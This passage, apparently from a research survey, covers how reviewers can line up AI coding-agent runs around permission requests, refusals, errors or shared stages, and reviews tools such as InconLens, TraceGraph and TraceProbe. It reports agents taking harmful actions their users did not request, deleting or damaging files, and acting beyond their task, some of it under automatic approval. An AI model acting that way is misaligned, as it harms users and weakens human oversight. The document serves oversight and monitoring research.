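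For coding agents, a sandbox removes most permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code permission prompts when actions inside the sandbox need no approval. OpenAI found that in a sample of its own Codex traffic, the automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that reached it, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If the reviewer was responsible for every block, these figures suggest that roughly 8% of actions needed approval (0.07% divided by 0.9%).

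Experienced users let agents do more without asking, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, while the share of sessions in which every action was approved automatically rose from about 20% to over 40%. Part of the increase in automatic approval may be people adjusting a product that asked about everything by default. A reviewer who looks only at refused permission requests will miss many of the objections of experienced users, who tend to let the agent work and stop it when they see a problem.

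### Twelve invented runs

Suppose 12 agents try to repair an online shop's payment code. Nine runs contain a permission request and four contain a refusal. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | First request (step) | First refusal (step) | First failed test (step) | Failed test, from first request | Failed test, from first refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 31 | 29 | +15 | −2 |
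| B | 22 | 22 | 20 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 9 | 40 | 38 | +29 | −2 |
| D | 12 | 26 | 23 | +11 | −3 |
| E | 18 | – | 33 | +15 | – |
| F | 7 | – | 25 | +18 | – |
| G | 25 | – | 12 | −13 | – |
| H | 11 | – | – | – | – |
| I | 16 | – | 30 | +14 | – |
| J | – | – | 19 | – | – |
| K | – | – | – | – | – |
| L | – | – | 27 | – | – |

Aligning on the first request keeps runs A to I. The failed tests are scattered from 13 steps before zero to 29 steps after it, so they appear to have little to do with the first request. The steps before zero show what the agent was doing when it first needed approval. If eight of the nine agents were trying to install the same missing package, the reviewer could install it in advance so that people wouldn't have to answer the request. The steps after zero show whether the installation worked and how soon the agent asked for something else.

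Aligning on the first refusal leaves only runs A to D, and every failed test is now two or three steps before zero. Perhaps the agents respond to a failed test by proposing something drastic, such as deleting the test database, and people refuse. To check this, the reviewer needs the approved requests too. Suppose the nine runs contain 31 requests, and people approved 27. If only 5 of those 27 came within three steps after a failed test, the pattern is worth investigating. If 24 did, these agents usually ask for something after a failed test, and the failures don't help explain the refusals. Aligning on all requests, with a strip for each, would show the approved and refused requests side by side.

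To the right of the refusal, the reviewer can see whether the agent proposed a different solution, asked the person what to do or stopped working. The word "reject" may not be enough to interpret that next step. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing a single action from refusing a whole approach. If a person refuses to let an agent delete the test database and the agent then asks to delete one table, it may have understood the objection or missed it completely. The reviewer could tell which only if the log recorded the person's reason.

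People are more likely to refuse a request when a run is already going wrong, so refusals could look harmful for the same reason that contrast dye did. Comparing approved and refused requests for the same kind of action would help, but the people who refused them may still have noticed a problem that isn't in the log.

### When the settings decide what appears

Runs J, K and L have no permission requests, possibly for different reasons. The agent in run J may have done all its work inside the sandbox, the user in run K may have turned off the prompts, and an automatic check in run L may have approved every action. If so, alignment drops all three runs even though only the agent in J never tried to cross a boundary.

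Settings like K's are common. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. On 14 August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a model checks actions in place of the user. A reviewer comparing runs from July and September could see far fewer requests in September even if the agents had behaved identically. OpenAI says that Codex sessions with automatic review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. If manual runs averaged 60 requests, automatic ones would average 0.3, so most would have no request to align on.

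The remaining requests also mean something different. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it goes back to asking the person. If a reviewer aligned runs on these requests, every run would have a blocked action shortly before zero because of this rule. In a manual run, the first request might be for a harmless package installation. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it can't ask anybody, so it ends the run at the same limit. Some of the runs with the most blocked actions would then be missing from the display.

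At the other extreme, if a person must approve every action, the first request comes with the agent's first action. Aligning runs on that request is then almost the same as aligning them on their start.

Reviewers can avoid much of this confusion by comparing only runs with the same approval setting. Claude Code logs permission mode changes, so a display could draw each mode as an interval event behind the steps to show reviewers where automatic approval began.

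Comparing outcomes between settings is harder. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Automatic checking may have prevented some harm, but people may also choose manual approval for riskier work, and the flagged sessions aren't a random sample of all sessions.

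### Waiting time and actions without a request

Suppose two agents each ask to run a command, and each hits an error three minutes after approval. The first agent gets approval immediately and the second after 45 minutes. On a clock axis, aligning the runs on the requests puts the errors at +3 and +48 minutes. Aligning them on the approvals puts both errors at +3, but shifts the second agent's earlier work 45 minutes to the left.

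Counting steps avoids the problem but doesn't show how long each wait lasted. A better display might draw each wait as a band of fixed width at zero, with the duration printed inside. The log also has to make clear whether it records the time of the request or of the answer. Claude Code's decision entry marks the answer, so if a person answered at 14:52 after a 40-minute wait, the agent asked at 14:12.

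The length of the wait for an answer is worth keeping, but it is easy to misread. An answer within one second to a long command suggests that nobody read it. After a 40-minute wait, the person may have studied the command carefully or may just have been away. In Yan's experiment, people who had to decide on all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on them in total, or about eight seconds per action.

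If an agent takes a harmful action without asking, there is no permission request to align on. Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions approved automatically. The share was smaller in Yan's experiment, where people with standing rules let 148 actions beyond the task go ahead. They approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A review that started from permission requests would miss those 15 and any harm done inside the sandbox.

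To investigate harm, the reviewer can align the runs on the action itself, such as the first file deletion. Every run with a deletion then stays on the screen, whether or not the agent asked permission first. Any request appears just before time zero, with the name of the person, rule or program that approved it.

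## Tools that line up agent runs by shared stages or states

Several tools from 2026 compare agent runs by the stages they go through or the situations they reach, instead of aligning them on one event. The comparison can then include runs that have no error or permission request.

### Stages that several runs go through

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for developers whose agents succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The tool is designed for systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, instructs others, such as a web-browsing agent and a coding agent.

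InconLens divides runs at "information nodes". A node is a point at which the agents have learned enough to move on to the next part of the task, however they learned it. If the node is "found the share price", one run might reach it through a website and another by running a script. The tool finds candidate nodes as follows:

1. It takes only the orchestrator's messages from the log, because these show what the agents are trying to do.
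2. It turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each message is to the one before. When the similarity falls below a threshold, a new segment begins.
3. A language model summarises each segment, and InconLens groups summaries that mean much the same thing.
4. The developer renames, merges, splits or deletes the proposed nodes. Only nodes the developer confirms are used.

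For example, the similarities between neighboring messages in a series of five might be 0.91, 0.88, 0.35 and 0.93. A threshold of 0.6 produces one cut, between the third and fourth messages, and a threshold of 0.9 adds another between the second and third. The orchestrator changes the subject both when it has found something and when it gives up on an approach, so a cut can mean either. The developer's check in step 4 is therefore important.

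A language model then judges which runs completed each node, and InconLens draws the nodes as a flow diagram. Links are thicker when more runs took that route. Green links show success, red links failure, and orange links runs that failed at first and then recovered.

Clicking a link opens the aligned sequence panel, which has one row per run. Each coloured block in a row is a stretch of work by one type of agent. The panel shows only the part of each run in the selected stage, so step 12 of one run can appear above step 140 of another. One row might show a little browsing, some coding and then a finished result, while the row below shows the browsing agent retrying repeatedly.

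This is close to what LifeLines2 does, with the stage in place of the sentinel event. The main difference is that the panel cuts off the rest of the run. If the agents misread a file two stages earlier, the developer has to open that stage separately to see the mistake.

Yan and colleagues tried InconLens on five runs of a task in which agents had to rebalance an investment portfolio. None of the runs finished. A developer who had helped design the tool saw in the panel that some runs kept searching websites for market data, while more successful ones switched to writing a script. The logs showed that websites had blocked the browsing agent with a test meant to keep out bots. The failed searches produced no explicit execution error, so aligning the runs on their first error message would probably not have revealed the problem.

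Five other people with experience of agent systems then evaluated the tool in sessions of about 70 minutes. They used the same portfolio example and completed five tasks that each specified which part of the interface to use. Afterwards they rated the workload and gave interviews. Average ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration were between 2.2 and 2.8 on a seven-point scale, where lower is better. One participant said comparing logs line by line used to take hours.

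These results suggest that developers can learn InconLens quickly and like it. They don't show that it helps people find the right cause, because Yan and colleagues describe no comparison with ordinary logs and don't report completion times or how many diagnoses were correct. High ratings alone are weak evidence, as the 2008 experiment showed with intervals of validity.

### Situations that recur across runs

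InconLens relies on an orchestrator that states its goals. Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEGRAPH*, match runs using only what the agents did and what came back. They describe each step with a set of keys, including the tool, the type of command, the kind of result, any file involved and the phase of the run. The similarity of two steps is

(total weight of the keys they share) / (total weight of all keys in either step).

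Rare keys have more weight. Take three steps with two keys each:

| Step | Keys and weights |
|---|---|
| A | Run a command (0.2), missing-key error (2.0) |
| B | Run a test (0.5), missing-key error (2.0) |
| C | Run a command (0.2), list of files (1.0) |

A shares one key with B and one with C, but its similarity to B is 2.0 / 2.7 ≈ 0.74 and its similarity to C is only 0.2 / 3.2 ≈ 0.06. Two agents that hit the same unusual error are probably in a similar situation, but two that both run commands may not be, because almost every agent does.

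TraceGraph pools the steps from all runs of a task and connects two steps if each is among the other's six closest matches. It then divides the graph into blocks whose steps stay connected even if any one of them is removed, so no block depends on a single accidental match. Each run becomes a path through the blocks. The data covered 427 tasks with an average of about 17 runs each, and the usable graphs averaged 16 blocks.

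In one programming task, a run by the model Qwen3-Next went back and forth between two blocks and never got out. A run by DeepSeek-R1 entered one of the same blocks but left it and solved the task. A reviewer could align both runs at the point where they entered that block and compare what they did next. Qwen3-Next entered it more than once, so the reviewer would have to choose whether to align on the first visit, the last or all of them, as with repeated pneumonias in LifeLines2. A third run, by Gemini, went straight to a more productive part of the graph and would probably drop out of the comparison.

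Nian and colleagues also mark "trap" blocks, where runs tend to end badly, and "core" blocks, where they tend to end well. They first score a block as

(successful runs that visited it + ½) / (all runs that visited it + 1) − average success rate for the task.

If half of all runs succeed, a block that ten runs visited, two of them successful, scores 2.5/11 − 0.5 ≈ −0.27. A block that only one run visited, and that run failed, scores 0.5/2 − 0.5 = −0.25, which is nearly as low on far less evidence. The next step spreads scores between neighbouring blocks, which should help somewhat.

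TraceGraph uses the runs' outcomes to decide which blocks are traps, so concluding from the same runs that traps cause failure would be circular. The blocks themselves don't have this problem, because TraceGraph builds them before it uses any outcomes.

Two annotators from the research team checked whether the blocks made sense. Excluding pairs they were unsure about, they judged two steps similar 84.8% of the time when both came from the same block and 40.2% when they came from different blocks. The gap between these rates was 89 percentage points for SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, but only 25 for a set of command-line tasks. If a reviewer aligned runs on a block, most steps at time zero would be comparable, but the display would leave out many comparable steps from other blocks.

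Nian and colleagues used the traps to help agents rather than reviewers. When a new run reached a situation resembling an earlier trap, they restarted it from that point with more randomness in the model's output. The success rate was 43.5%, compared with 40.4% when runs continued unchanged from the same point. This comparison doesn't show that traps are better places to intervene than other points in the run.

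### A failed run beside a successful one

TraceProbe, described by Shu, Chong and colleagues in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), compares two runs at a time. It first converts the logs of different coding agents into the same nine types of action, such as reading a file, searching or running a command. It also records each action's target and outcome, such as whether a later edit reversed it.

A component called Converge then compares a run with a reference run, usually a successful attempt at the same task. It finds the longest list of matching actions that appear in both runs in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. Here is a made-up example:

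| Reference run | Compared run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a function | Search for a function | Match |
| – | Read file B | Out of order |
| – | Read file C | No match |
| Read file A | Read file A | Match |
| Read file B | – | Out of order |
| Edit file A | Edit file A | Match |
| Run the tests | Run the tests | Match |

This alignment has four matches. Converge groups neighbouring actions that don't match or are out of order, so the compared run departs from the reference at steps 2 and 3. But matching "Read file B" instead of "Read file A" would also give four matches, and the departure would then be at steps 3 and 4. The step at which two runs diverge is therefore sometimes arbitrary, even if a fixed rule makes the program choose the same answer every time.

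Converge then classifies the differences, for example as exploring irrelevant files or rewriting the same file twice in quick succession. In one real pair of runs, both agents solved the task, but one took 10 steps and the other took 49, with repeated failures.

Shu and colleagues applied TraceProbe to 2,500 runs. When GPT-5.4 failed a task in one of two coding programs, Codex or OpenCode, and solved it in the other, the two runs differed noticeably in their choice of files 95.0% of the time. The figure was almost as high, 93.0%, in a broader comparison of the same two set-ups that wasn't limited to failures, so a difference in files was a weak clue to the failure. It was a more useful clue with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode, where the corresponding figures were 38.5% and 18.6%.

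The choice of reference run also affects some ratings more than others. When Shu and colleagues replaced the reference with the shortest successful run, the rating for file choice changed in 0.69% of comparisons and the rating for unstable edits in 22.1%. They say they haven't yet tested whether TraceProbe's diagnoses help practitioners.

*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a successful run helps diagnose a failed one. The study ran an IBM agent system on 24 tasks with three language models. On 13 tasks, at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, which produced 26 pairs of successful and failed runs. GPT-4o diagnosed each failure twice, once from the failed run alone and once from both runs.

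The researchers then compared the diagnoses by hand and judged the diagnosis based on both runs to be better for 12 pairs and about equal for the other 14. In one task, the agents had to check whether anyone had answered a question about a T-shirt fading in the wash. GPT-4o's diagnosis from the failed run alone was that the planning agent had produced no output. Its diagnosis from both runs was that the planning agent had searched for product reviews instead of answers to the question.

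The result is encouraging but small. With three models, every task with mixed results produces exactly two pairs, and these share a run, so the 26 pairs are not independent tests. Mulian and colleagues don't say that the people comparing the diagnoses were unaware of which was which. Most importantly for reviewers, a model made the diagnoses, and it received both runs without a display that lined them up. The experiment therefore supports giving whoever investigates a failure a successful run for comparison, but it provides little evidence about how to arrange the two on a screen.

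### Ranking runs without aligning them

A figure in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks much like LifeLines2 without alignment. It shows agents' attempts to write software for analysing videos of fruit flies. Each attempt is a horizontal bar, divided into sections for successive versions of the agent's solution. Darker sections are worse versions, and red ticks mark the steps at which the agent looked at an image. The bars are sorted by final score, with the best at the top.

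The ranking works well here. The bars for the task of tracking each fly's body have many red ticks but show no steady improvement from dark to light, while the bars for a task with a clear numerical target generally get lighter. Every bar starts at the first step, which suits a question about progress over a whole attempt.

It is harder to see from the figure whether looking at an image helped, because the ticks are scattered along the bars. Aligning the attempts on each tick would put the versions before and after it side by side. It would also remove every attempt by Terminus-2, one of the study's agent programs, because it never looked at images.

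Horstmann and colleagues answered the question by reading the logs. They grouped image views that served the same purpose and classified what followed. Sometimes the agent found and fixed a problem, but more often it looked at the wrong thing, missed a visible fault or explained one away. An aligned display might have helped the researchers find these episodes faster. They would still have had to read the logs, because an agent may simply carry on whether it missed a fault or explained it away.

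### What each kind of anchor needs

| Runs aligned on | Needed from the logs | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| One event | An event that is already marked, or a label that reviewers agree on | Runs without the event |
| A stage, as in InconLens | Messages that reveal the agents' current goal, and a developer to check the stages | Runs that never attempt the stage |
| A state, as in TraceGraph | Tools, commands, results and files recorded in the same way, with enough runs per task | Runs that never reach the state |
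| A reference run, as in TraceProbe | Comparable actions, with their targets and results | Tasks without a suitable reference, such as those no agent solved |

Which runs you see depends on whether you put the start or the end of a stage at time zero. If 12 agents start looking for share prices and 9 find them, aligning on the moment they find the prices removes the three runs that got stuck, which are the ones a reviewer most wants to see. Aligning on the start of the search keeps all 12.

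Aligning runs by stage helps a reviewer find out why some runs got through a part of the task and others didn't. It is less useful for finding out what led up to a file deletion, which could happen at any stage. Aligning the runs on the deletion itself works better for that, and the runs don't need to have much else in common. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that shared stages are hard to define when agents take very different routes. Broad stages hide important details, while narrow ones may occur in only a few runs.

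Matching exact steps has a similar problem. *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that agents can solve the same task with different tools, in a different order or with steps missing, so it matches small groups of related actions instead.

### Studies of people reviewing runs

A limited search of recent preprints found no study in which people reviewed agent runs aligned on an event, though one may exist elsewhere. The studies it found test other things.

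Most user studies of these tools give each participant one run at a time. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display of parts of agent runs with a coding agent's ordinary logs. People answered 95% of questions correctly with the display and 76% with the logs. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people each answered questions about one run in a new interface and another in an existing dashboard. The 14 participants in *Atlas* (2026) also reviewed one run in each of two interfaces. These studies can show that a better picture of a single run helps, as the early experiment with LifeLines did. However, participants had no other runs of the same task to line up.

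Across three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people miss errors when a display only lists and summarises an agent's steps.

*Agent ATO* (2026), one of two tools that involve several runs, draws each run as a row of rectangles in the order of the agent's interactions. Its two case studies include a comparison of repeated runs. They demonstrate the tool but don't measure whether reviewers do better with it.

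*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) had five people search sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They rated the new viewer 8 or 9 out of 10, but everyone used the two interfaces in the same order, and the tasks may have favoured visual search. Participants also had to find a run with a given feature, whereas a reviewer using alignment would start from such an event and look for what the runs have in common around it.

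The labels for such a study already exist for some web agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers examined the actions and screenshots of failed runs and marked the "first consequential error" in each, which they defined as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing the task with the actions it had left.
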